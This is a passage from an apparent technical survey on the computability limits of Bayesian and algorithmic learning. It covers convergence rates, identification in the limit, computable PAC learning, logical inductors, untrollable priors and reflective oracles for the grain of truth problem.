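with a plus sign if toss t lands 1 and a minus sign if it lands 0. Future tosses contribute 0 on average, so the agent's estimate after n tosses is the sum of the first n terms. The estimates converge on every history, because the later terms add up to at most H − H(n) in absolute value. But when the i-th program halts and enters the total, the estimate jumps by at least 2⁻ⁱ. From a computable rate we could find a stage after which no jump of that size is possible, and so decide whether the program ever halts. There is no computable rate on any history, random or not.

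| Nonnegative, lower semicomputable quantities | Histories on which all the estimates converge | Is there a computable rate? |
|---|---|---|
| fᵖ has a computable expected value, p ≥ 1 | Schnorr random | yes for yes-or-no questions, and for all these quantities if the history is computably dominated |
| f has fast lower approximations of unknown accuracy, p > 1 | maximal Doob random | no general result |
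| fᵖ has a finite expected value, p > 1 | density random | under the fair-coin measure, every such history has a quantity without one |

### Is "with probability 1" a good enough guarantee?

Lévy's theorem makes a Bayesian agent certain that it will learn the truth. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) objects that this makes rationality require a kind of arrogance. In one of Belot's examples, an agent sees a binary sequence one digit at a time and wants to know whether it encodes a rational number. A simpler question is whether the sequence is all 0s from some point on. Suppose the prior is open-minded about this, meaning that after any finite string, some continuation brings the probability of "yes" to at least 1/2 and another brings it below 1/2. By alternating these continuations, we can construct a sequence on which the agent's probability never converges to the truth.

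Belot argues that such failures are topologically typical. In a game where two players take turns extending a finite string, a set of histories is meagre, or topologically negligible, if the second player can always keep the final history out of it. Here the second player can make the agent fail by adding, on each turn, one continuation that raises the probability and another that lowers it. The histories on which the agent succeeds are therefore meagre, although the agent gives them a total probability of 1.

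Some philosophers have also worried that a Bayesian could assign probability 0 to whichever histories would keep its estimates from converging. Huttegger and colleagues reply that the excluded set is not arbitrary. For the classes of quantities they study, the histories on which some estimate fails to converge are exactly those that fail an effective standard of randomness for the agent's prior.

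This answers the charge of arbitrariness but not Belot's claim about typicality, because the random histories are meagre. Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability* that even the histories in which the frequency of 1s converges to 1/2 are meagre. The second player can keep adding runs of 1s long enough to push the frequency above 0.9. If meagre sets count as atypical, a fair coin that lands 1 half the time in the long run is behaving atypically, which is a reason not to judge the agent's confidence by that standard.

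Zaffora Blando also shows that the two kinds of typicality agree for several classes of questions. One example is whether an event occurs, when finitely many observations can confirm it and the prior gives every finite string positive probability. If some continuation of the current string confirms the event, the second player can add that continuation, and the agent then correctly assigns the event probability 1. If no continuation does, the observations have already ruled the event out, and the agent correctly assigns it probability 0.

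*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* argues that Belot's worry mostly disappears if we understand convergence in terms of an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. On this reading, for any ε, the agent assigns probability at least 1 − ε to being within ε of the truth after enough observations. A computable agent can use this guarantee only if it can compute how many observations are enough, which it cannot do for the sum of coin tosses weighted by H(t).

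### Learning by guesses that may change

The revisable procedures that Gold and Putnam introduced in 1965 also provide a model of learning. A learner reads longer and longer beginnings of a sequence, and after each one it guesses a program that prints the whole sequence. It identifies the sequence in the limit if it changes its guess only finitely often and the final guess is correct. The learner need not know when it has reached its final guess.

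If a program can list the candidate programs, and each candidate prints an infinite sequence, the learner can identify any of these sequences by always guessing the first candidate that fits the data so far. This works for the primitive recursive sequences, which programs can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. But no learner identifies every computable sequence. Suppose one did. For any finite string x, the sequences x0000… and x1000… are different, so the learner must end with different guesses on them, and on at least one it must abandon the guess it made after x. We can search for an extension of x where its guess changes, then repeat the search from there. This produces a computable sequence on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

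When the data are random, the learner guesses a measure rather than a sequence. Barmpalias (2017), in *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit*, points out that the learner must succeed on sequences that are random for the candidate measures, not on the candidates themselves. One sequence may also fit several measures. Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, give the example of a machine that tosses a coin to decide whether to print 0s forever or to imitate a second machine. Any plausible output of the second machine is also a plausible output of the first. They therefore count a guess as correct if the sequence is Martin-Löf random for the guessed measure.

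### Can a learner name the measure?

Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, prove that a learner can identify the true measure in the limit if it belongs to a suitable list. For example, the list might contain coins with rational biases, ordered as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on. After n tosses, the learner guesses the first fraction within a tolerance of n^(−1/3) of the observed frequency of 1s. If the true bias is 1/3, the learner will typically drop the guess 1/2 after a little over 200 tosses, when the tolerance falls below 1/6. The error in the observed frequency shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2), which is faster than the tolerance, so with probability 1 the frequency eventually stays within the tolerance of 1/3 and the guess never changes again.

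Their theorem covers independent draws from any computable distribution on the natural numbers that belongs to a set whose members, or non-members, a program can list. It also covers many Markov chains. For data with arbitrary dependence, they prove that if the sequence is Martin-Löf random for some measure in such a set, a learner can identify one such measure, though it may not be the one that produced the data.

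Vitányi and Chater apply this to how children learn language. Gold had shown that a learner who hears only grammatical sentences may settle on a grammar that allows too many sentences and never correct it, because nothing the learner hears will contradict it. But if the sentences are random draws from a probability distribution, the absence of a sentence is also evidence. If a grammar gives "I enjoy to sing" a probability of one in a million, the chance of never hearing it in ten million independent sentences is about 1 in 22,000.

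An earlier version of their paper made a stronger claim, which Bienvenu and colleagues proved false even for coins. No learner can identify the bias from every sequence that is random for a coin with a computable bias. Nor can any learner succeed on every such coin with at least some fixed positive probability, however small. This result does not extend to the rational biases because a program can list them all, which no program can do for the computable biases.

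Suppose, for contradiction, that for every coin with a computable bias, a learner succeeds with probability at least δ. A guess is visibly wrong if a program can eventually detect that the sequence fits it too badly. Bienvenu and colleagues find a small interval of biases in which the probability of a visibly wrong guess after some stage is at most a fixed number q, and a computable bias in that interval for which this probability is almost q. At a long enough string length, the learner has only finitely many possible guesses, so we can move the bias very slightly to another computable value that differs from all of them. Strings of that length are about as likely as before, so the old mistakes are too. But guesses that were right are now wrong, so the probability of a visibly wrong guess rises by almost δ, to above q.

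The general theorem applies to any class of measures that satisfies three conditions. First, a program can list the small regions in the space of measures that contain no member of the class. Second, a program can list the small regions that do contain a member. Third, for any computable measure ν, every region that contains a member of the class contains a computable member that shares no random sequence with ν. The class of all coins satisfies these conditions, but the class of rational coins fails the first because rational coins come arbitrarily close to irrational ones. The class of mixtures of the all-0 and all-1 histories fails the third, and an agent can learn these mixtures from the first digit alone.

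Learning becomes possible again if the guesses never have to settle. Bienvenu and colleagues construct a single learner that works for every sequence that is random for some computable measure. From some point on, the sequence is random for every measure the learner guesses, but the learner may keep changing its guess forever, and the fit may get worse without limit. They measure the fit of a guess μ by its randomness deficiency, which is roughly the largest amount by which −log₂ μ(x) exceeds the length of the shortest program for x, over all beginnings x of the sequence. If the deficiency must stay below any fixed bound, the impossibility result applies again.

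### Learning from a finite sample

A learner that succeeds only in the limit may be unable to determine how many observations it needs. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning requires that some number fixed in advance be enough, whatever the source of the data. In the standard case, a hypothesis labels every natural number 0 or 1, and the learner sees labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. A class of hypotheses is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, some sample size guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error rate is within ε of the best in the class.

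This is possible exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each hypothesis labels numbers 1 from some threshold upward and 0 below it. These hypotheses can give any single number either label, but they can't label a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0, so their VC dimension is 1. When the dimension is finite, the learner only needs to pick a hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample. The classical theorem doesn't require that a program can find one.

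Agarwal and colleagues began the study of computable PAC learners in 2020. Sterkenburg's *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) describes one of their classes, which encodes the halting problem. Its i-th hypothesis labels 2i with 1, labels 2i + 1 with 1 exactly if the i-th program halts on input i, and labels everything else 0. Suppose a computable PAC learner for this class could output only hypotheses in it. Given enough copies of the example "2i has label 1", it would have to output the i-th hypothesis, the only one that fits. We could then run that hypothesis on 2i + 1 to find out whether the program halts. No computable procedure can do this for every i, so no such learner exists.

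A computable learner can avoid the problem by using hypotheses outside the class. Every hypothesis in the class assigns the label 1 to at most two numbers, and a program can find the best of all hypotheses that do this. Sterkenburg constructed another class, of VC dimension 1, that no computable learner can learn even if it may use hypotheses outside the class.

Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023) prove in *Find a witness or shatter* that a class has a computable learner exactly when, for some k, a program can take any k + 1 numbers and find a labelling of them that no hypothesis in the class produces. Such a labelling always exists if the VC dimension is at most k, but there may be no program that finds it.

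We can construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 for which no program can do this. For every program and every k, we reserve a separate block of k + 1 numbers and run the program on that block. If it prints a labelling, we add the hypothesis that has this labelling on the block and labels everything else 0. Each program therefore fails on every block reserved for it. But at most one hypothesis has any 1s in a given block, so the class can't label any two numbers in all four ways.

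*Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) collects the criteria for different kinds of computable learner. In each case, the hypothesis class must also have finite VC dimension.

| Requirement on the computable learner | A program must be able to find |
|---|---|
| output only hypotheses in the class, with a computable bound on the sample size | a hypothesis in the class with the fewest errors on any sample |
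| output only hypotheses in the class | a hypothesis in the class whose excess errors, as a share of the sample, vanish as the sample grows |
| output any hypothesis | for some k, a labelling of any k + 1 numbers that no hypothesis in the class produces |

The first two requirements are different. Delle Rose and colleagues construct a class that a computable learner can learn using only hypotheses from the class. Every such learner needs only finitely many examples, but no program can compute an upper bound on that number. A learner that may use hypotheses outside the class can always avoid this problem, because every class that a computable learner can learn lies inside a larger class for which a program can find the hypothesis with the fewest errors. A sample of order n² log n is then enough for an accuracy and failure probability of 1/n.

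Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025), in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*, extend these results to any finite number of labels. They characterise computable learning using a computable version of the Natarajan dimension, which generalises the VC dimension. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) studies learners that predict labels one at a time. Without computability limits, a class that is learnable when some hypothesis fits all the data is also learnable when none does and the learner need only compete with the best hypothesis. This can fail for computable learners, because a learner designed for data that some hypothesis fits may run forever on other data. The two kinds of learning are again equivalent if a program can list the hypotheses in the class.

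Finding out which classes are learnable is also hard. Sterkenburg shows that deciding whether a class has a computable learner that uses only hypotheses in the class and has a computable sample size is as hard as any problem in Σ⁰₃, so even a program that may revise its answer any finite number of times can't get every case right.

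## What can an agent believe about mathematical questions that no program decides?

Some questions stay open however much an agent observes, such as whether program 2 ever halts. Because we can code programs and their computations as numbers, "program 2 never halts" is a sentence of arithmetic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls doubt about such sentences logical uncertainty. One of its examples is the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. Someone who has not calculated this digit might reasonably give a 10% probability that it is a 7. But if it is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and probability theory requires an agent to be at least as sure of a consequence as of its premises. A Bayesian agent that is certain of the axioms must therefore be certain of every digit of π.

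### Coherent probabilities on sentences

Peano arithmetic is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. A sentence is provable if it follows from the axioms and refutable if its negation does. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some sentences are neither, assuming that the axioms are consistent. An assignment P of numbers between 0 and 1 to the sentences of arithmetic is coherent if

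- P(φ) = 1 whenever Peano arithmetic proves φ
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever Peano arithmetic proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

It follows that P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ), so refutable sentences have probability 0, and that P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) if φ provably implies ψ.

Gaifman and Snir (1982) associate each sentence with the set of worlds in which it is true. For a coherent assignment, we can take the worlds to be the completions of Peano arithmetic. A completion is a consistent set of sentences that contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic and, for each sentence, either the sentence or its negation. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that every coherent assignment corresponds to a countably additive probability measure on these worlds. Some of the worlds contain the false sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", because Peano arithmetic cannot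 refute it.

### Why is no coherent assignment computable?

Suppose a program computes a coherent assignment P. Then we can write a program, Separate, that takes a sentence φ, computes P(φ) to within 1/4, and answers "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. The result is at least 3/4 for a provable sentence, so the answer is "yes", and at most 1/4 for a refutable one, so the answer is "no". Separate always stops, and it may give either answer for a sentence that is neither provable nor refutable.

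No such program can exist. Suppose it did, and we wrote a second program, Echo, which takes the text of a program p and forms the sentence "p, run on its own text, stops and prints 'no'". Echo gives this sentence to Separate and prints the answer. We then run Echo on its own text. If it prints "no", the sentence is true, and Peano arithmetic proves it, because every step of a finished computation can be verified in it. Separate should therefore have answered "yes" instead of "no". If Echo prints "yes", the sentence is false and Peano arithmetic refutes it, so Separate should have answered "no" instead of "yes".

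A program that only approximated the probabilities from below would not help. P(φ) and P(not φ) add up to 1, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, and P would be computable, as any lower semicomputable probability measure is.

Mercier and colleagues prove the theorem differently. Given a computable P, a program could go through all the sentences in order and choose each sentence or its negation so that the conjunction of its choices always has positive probability. The program would produce a completion of Peano arithmetic, and Gödel's theorem implies that no program can do that.

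A coherent assignment can be limit-computable, however. A program with a halting oracle can go through the sentences in order and accept each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. It uses the oracle to check whether a refutation exists. Giving probability 1 to the accepted sentences and 0 to the others is coherent, but an agent with these beliefs can never change them by conditioning. Mercier and colleagues therefore add symbols for empirical facts and mix several such assignments, each with different starting assumptions about those facts. Conditioning can then shift probability between the assignments.

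They still consider limit-computable probabilities useless to finite reasoners, for whom "a miss here is as good as a mile". The limit computation of a coherent assignment doesn't come with a rate at which its error shrinks, whereas statisticians who use methods that are exact only in the limit can often say how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows.

### Beliefs as market prices

We could instead ask for beliefs that a program can calculate each day and that become coherent in the limit. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits Abram Demski with a probability assignment of this kind in 2012. But convergence alone is a weak requirement. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that an approximation might give a theorem an arbitrary probability until the day it finds a proof, then switch to 1.

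Garrabrant and colleagues set a stricter standard by treating probabilities as prices. A share of a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Each day, a program outputs a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. A theorem prover produces a growing list that eventually includes every theorem of Peano arithmetic.

A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices through that day. We value the trader's holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means its potential losses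 are limited but its potential gains are not. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked less than $5, and from then on every share it holds is worth $1. Its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

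A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in total, because at least one of the two sentences is true in every assignment of truth values consistent with what has been proved.

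### How to compute such prices

The prices for a day depend on what traders will do at those prices. This circularity could let a trader profit whatever the price is. For the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", a trader would profit at every price if it could buy whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell otherwise. Continuity rules this strategy out, because a continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

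Some prices are safe against a single trader, as a rule for adjusting prices shows. The rule raises each price by the number of shares that the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, without going above $1 or below $0. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain, no matter what turns out to be true. A program can search for rational prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most $1 in total.

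We next combine all the traders into one. A program can list them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and replacing any strategy that is not ready in time with "do nothing". For each trader and each whole-dollar budget b, we make a copy of the trader and scale down its trades so that it never loses more than b in any valuation still open. The combined trader includes the k-th trader's copy with budget b at weight 2^(−k−b). If one of the traders exploits the market, so does the combination, because the other copies together lose at most $2. But we choose the daily prices to be safe against the combination, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

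*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. Some limit is necessary, because a trader with unlimited time could calculate in advance the day's price of the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". It could buy one share if the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, wait for the theorem prover to settle the sentence, then repeat this with a later day's version, making at least 50 cents each time. This is Putnam's diagonal argument with a trader in place of a sequence. The construction above avoids it because a program can list all the polynomial-time traders, but not all the computable ones.

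### What do the prices converge to?

The price of every sentence converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are also coherent. For example, if the price of a theorem stayed below 1 − ε, a trader could wait for its proof and then profit by buying a share every day.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a sentence has limiting probability 0 only if it is refutable, and 1 only if it is provable. For the first part, suppose the price of an irrefutable sentence fell toward 0. A trader could buy one share once the price was below 50 cents, another once it was below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, yet the number of shares would grow without limit, and some valuation would always make each share worth $1.

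The prices can also be accurate long before proofs are found. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, the price of φₙ on day n converges to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. For each n, running the program proves the sentence "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n". For large enough n, the market prices this sentence near 1 by day n, even if the run takes much longer.

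Garrabrant and colleagues compare the limiting beliefs with the universal prior M by adding new symbols b₁, b₂, … for yes-or-no facts that the axioms do not mention. The limiting probabilities of statements such as "b₁ and not b₂" define a measure on binary sequences. They prove that this measure dominates M but that M does not dominate it. The measure gives positive probability to sequences that encode a completion of Peano arithmetic, while M gives them probability 0 because no program that tosses coins can print such a completion with positive probability. Like the normalised version of M, the measure is limit-computable, so by Hutter's theorem it cannot dominate every limit-computable measure.

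The limiting prices are limit-computable but not computable, because they are coherent, and no error bound holds on any given date. Each day's prices are exact fractions that a program prints, but nobody can calculate from them how far they are from the limit. (One proposal nevertheless takes these revisable prices as a model for utilities that no program computes.)

Even for theorems alone, no program can calculate a bound on how long prices take to converge, because such a program would let us decide provability, which no program can do. Suppose a program could calculate, for any φ and ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable. We could then run two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and one for an ε and a day after the calculated one on which the price is at or below 1 − ε. If φ is not provable, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds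 for some ε.

The criterion also doesn't constrain prices over any finite period. A logical inductor would still be one if we set all its prices to 0 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Their results about timely prices are stronger than convergence, but they answer only part of Mercier and colleagues' complaint, because these results also begin to hold at an unknown date.

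### Certainty about one kind of truth, error about the next

If an agent checks more and more cases of a true universal statement and never finds an exception, we might want its belief in the statement to approach certainty. These statements are the true Π⁰₁ sentences, such as "program n never halts" when it never does. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that if an agent with some plausible coherence properties has computable beliefs that converge to 1 on every true Π⁰₁ sentence, those beliefs converge to arbitrarily low probabilities on some short, true Π⁰₂ sentences. This statement of the theorem follows the abstract in *New report* (2014), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

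We can prove a version of this with a program E that refers to its own text. Let P₁, P₂, … be the computable sequence of beliefs, and let ψ be the Π⁰₂ sentence "E stops on every input". On input k ≥ 1, E searches for a day n > k on which Pₙ(ψ) < 1/k, and stops if it finds one.

Suppose E never stops on some input k. Then Pₙ(ψ) is at least 1/k on every day after k, so its limit is at least 1/k. But "E never stops on input k" is a true Π⁰₁ sentence, so the agent's belief in it converges to 1. That sentence implies that ψ is false, so by coherence the belief in ψ converges to 0, which is a contradiction. Hence E stops on every input, and ψ is true. Because E stops on every input k, there is always a day after k on which the belief in ψ is below 1/k. Since the beliefs converge, their limit is 0, so the agent becomes certain that ψ is false even though it is true.

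The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the agent comes to believe every true Π⁰₁ sentence. It uses coherence only once, to ensure that an agent certain of a sentence disbelieves whatever contradicts it. The beliefs must be computable because E has to calculate them. Without this requirement, an agent could believe all and only the truths of arithmetic.

Logical inductors do not satisfy the main assumption, so the theorem does not show that they make this error. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is a true Π⁰₁ sentence that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, so its limiting price is below 1. Yet for each n, "no proof of a contradiction has fewer than n symbols" can be proved by checking all the short proofs, and the price of the n-th such sentence on day n converges to 1. A logical inductor thus becomes confident of each case in turn while keeping some doubt about the generalisation. By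 Sawin and Demski's theorem, any computable sequence of beliefs with a coherent limit must either keep some doubts of this kind or become certain of something false, so keeping them need not be a failure to learn from evidence.

The original demand is part of a more general requirement, the Gaifman condition, which says that the probability of "ψ(n) holds for all n" must equal the limit of the probabilities that the first n cases all hold. Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent assignment satisfying this condition must give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. Provability gives simple sentences the right values, and the condition then determines the values of sentences with each further layer of quantifiers. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so the assignment lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

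Gaifman and Snir accept this consequence, since their worlds all share the ordinary natural numbers and differ only in empirical facts. They count a probability as definable if its values on simple empirical sentences are definable. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the arithmetic that made the language expressive. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) shows that the Gaifman condition also conflicts with giving every satisfiable sentence a positive probability. For example, "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is satisfiable, but the condition gives it probability 0.

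### Updating on proofs

A more conventional Bayesian agent could start from a computable prior that respects only "and", "or" and "not", then condition on theorems as it sees their proofs. For example, it could start by treating every sentence that is not built from others with these words as a separate fair coin toss. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that whoever chooses the order of the proofs can then push the agent's belief in a sentence as far up or down as they like.

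Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to a sentence A and, independently, to a theorem B whose proof it has not seen. Since B is provable, so is "A implies B". Conditioning on this implication rules out the case where A is true and B is false, so the probability of A drops to 1/3. A second such theorem used in the same way lowers it to 1/5, and ten lower it to 1/1025. None of these theorems is evidence against A, and seeing their proofs would restore A's probability to 1/2. But there are infinitely many theorems, so a manipulator can drive the agent's belief in A up and down forever.

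*An Untrollable Mathematician* gives a prior that prevents this. The agent assumes that nature draws sentences one at a time at random, so an undecided sentence's probability is always at least its chance of being drawn next. If a sentence and its negation each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn next, the sentence's probability stays between 0.001 and 0.999 until a proof settles it, whatever order the proofs come in. The agent's beliefs also converge. Logical inductors' beliefs converge for a different reason, which is that a trader could profit from the swings if market prices swung forever.

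Mercier and colleagues suggest a weaker form of coherence, in which an agent need not be certain of all theorems but must be certain of B once it has learned both A and "A implies B". They leave open whether an agent with a computable prior can meet this requirement and still learn anything interesting about arithmetic.

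## Can an agent give weight to a world that contains agents like itself?

In repeated matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time in each round. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Each player wants to predict an opponent whose choices depend on a similar prediction. A Bayesian player starts with a prior over the opponent's possible strategies and updates it after every round.

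A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies its opponents actually use. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied infinitely repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs and responds optimally to beliefs that contain a grain of truth. They proved that the players eventually predict the game accurately, and that play comes as close as we like to a Nash equilibrium, in which every strategy is a best response to the others.

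The claim about prediction follows from dominance. A grain of truth is sufficient for good forecasts but not necessary, as the example of a uniform prior over a coin's biases showed.

### Why best responses leave the class

The theorem assumes a grain of truth without showing how players could come to have one. One small example where they do is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Consider a class of strategies that cooperate until some round, or forever, and switch to permanent defection at once if the opponent defects. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that the best response to any prior over this class is itself in the class. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

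This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A patient player that may be facing tit-for-tat can gain by cooperating again after both have defected, but every strategy in the enlarged class defects at that point.

The class of all computable strategies fails too. Suppose the matcher's prior gives positive probability to every computable strategy for matching pennies and, for simplicity, that the matcher values only the current round. If a program could compute the matcher's best response, the mismatcher could run that program and, as in the diagonal argument, play the opposite of whichever choice looked likelier. The matcher would have at best little more than an even chance of winning any round. But this mismatcher's strategy is computable, so the matcher would learn to predict it, and a best response would win almost every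 round. This contradiction shows that no program computes the best response. If both players have such priors, both end up playing strategies that neither prior includes. Giving the programs a halting oracle only moves the problem up a level, as it did for predictors.

AIXI has the same difficulty, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Its prior covers only lower semicomputable environments. An environment could pass our actions to a copy of AIXI as observations and show us the copy's responses. The probabilities of those responses sum to one, so if this environment were lower semicomputable, it would also be computable, and we could use it to compute AIXI's policy. No program can compute that policy, so the environment is not lower semicomputable. AIXI therefore gives it no weight and has no guarantee of learning to predict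 its copy.

The problem arises even without limits on computability. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, if players optimise against beliefs that are diverse in a certain sense, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. A later paper, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), proves a more general impossibility theorem. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that for play to converge, players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the class. This weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, but it does not provide a broad class of strategies that contains its own best responses.

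### An oracle that may answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids needing a stronger oracle each time. Unlike a halting oracle, a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use that same oracle.

Each query names a program, which may toss coins and query the oracle, and a threshold p between 0 and 1. The query asks whether the program prints 1 with probability above p. The oracle must meet two conditions:

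- If the program prints 1 with probability above p, the answer is always "yes".
- If the program prints 0 with probability above 1 − p, the answer is always "no".

In every other case, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. If the program always prints 0 or 1, this happens only when it prints 1 with probability exactly p. A program that sometimes runs forever leaves the oracle more freedom. If it prints 1 with probability 0.6, prints 0 with probability 0.1, and otherwise never stops, the conditions fix the answer only for thresholds below 0.6 or above 0.9.

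A program can query the oracle about whether it will itself print 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite, printing 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". Let q be the probability that the oracle answers "yes", so the program prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, the program would print 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer "yes" and q would be 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer "no" and q would be 0. So q must be 1/2. The program then prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the borderline case in which the oracle may answer at random. If the program uses a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle must answer "yes" with probability 0.7.

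A more elaborate program could ask the question a hundred times and act against the majority. It still could not contradict the oracle, because its probability of printing 1 is a continuous function f(q) of the probability q that the oracle says "yes". If f(1) is at least p, the oracle can say "yes" every time. If f(0) is at most p, it can say "no" every time. Otherwise f(0) is above p and f(1) is below it, so f(q) equals p for some q between 0 and 1, and the oracle can say "yes" with that probability.

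### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle has to answer infinitely many queries consistently, and the programs it is asked about may query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to handle all the queries at once.

Assign a number between 0 and 1 to every query, as the probability of a "yes", and another to every program at every stage of its run, as the probability that it will print 1. Most assignments are inconsistent, so we define the acceptable ways to revise one:

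- A query with threshold p gets 1 if the program's number is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any value from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
- A program that has just printed a symbol gets 1 or 0 accordingly.
- A program about to take an ordinary step gets the number of the stage that follows. If the step is a coin toss or an oracle query, it gets the average over the possible next stages, weighted by their assigned probabilities.

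The acceptable revisions of any assignment form a nonempty set that contains every weighted average of its members. If a sequence of assignments and a sequence of their acceptable revisions both converge, the limit of the revisions is an acceptable revision of the limit of the assignments. Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some assignment is an acceptable revision of itself. The numbers that this assignment gives the queries define a reflective oracle.

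The proof requires that the oracle can answer at random. If it could answer only "yes" or "no" with certainty, the only acceptable values for a borderline query would be 0 and 1. The set of acceptable values would no longer contain its averages, and there would be no fixed point, as the program that does the opposite shows.

This proof doesn't show how to find an oracle, but Leike and colleagues give a search that converges to one. At stage k, they consider tables that answer the first k queries with probabilities in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. They run the programs for k steps to check whether a table already violates a condition. The search extends a consistent table to the next stage and backtracks when no extension works. Each table has only finitely many extensions, so the search backtracks to any given stage only finitely often. The answers therefore converge, which makes the resulting oracle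 limit-computable.

So no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If one could, it would work with the limit-computable oracle, and by the limit lemma it could then calculate that oracle's answer probabilities to any precision. A program could work out in advance how likely the oracle was to say "yes" to a question about the program's own output, then do the opposite with certainty. Its output would no longer be borderline, and the oracle's answer would be wrong.

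### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues consider every environment that a program with a fixed reflective oracle can simulate. Some of these programs run forever, but the oracle supplies the missing probabilities. In the simplest version, each program has a single cut-off, and the oracle answers "yes" below it and "no" above it. We can find this cut-off by binary search and treat it as the program's probability of printing 1. In the example above, it lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Every program therefore yields a proper measure, so listing the programs also lists their measures, whereas no ordinary program can list the computable measures.

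A program with the oracle can also compute a mixture that dominates the whole list. Weights based on program length usually add up to less than 1, so the mixture must also be completed. Wyeth and colleagues complete it with a program that queries the oracle about its own text and uses its own completed probabilities to calculate the next forecast.

The diagonal argument does not rule this out. The list includes a program that estimates the mixture's forecasts to within 0.1 and always prints the symbol that looks less likely, so the mixture gives any n symbols that this program can print a probability of at most 0.6ⁿ. An ordinary program of this kind would print one sequence with certainty, which would contradict dominance. But if this program has weight w in the mixture, dominance implies that it prints any particular n symbols with probability at most 0.6ⁿ/w. Its output must therefore be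 random, even if it never tosses a coin itself. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers in borderline cases.

Best responses stay in the class because the oracle can compare actions. If actions a and b have values V(a) and V(b) between 0 and 1, the agent builds a program that prints 1 with probability (V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. For values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action a. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are optimal.

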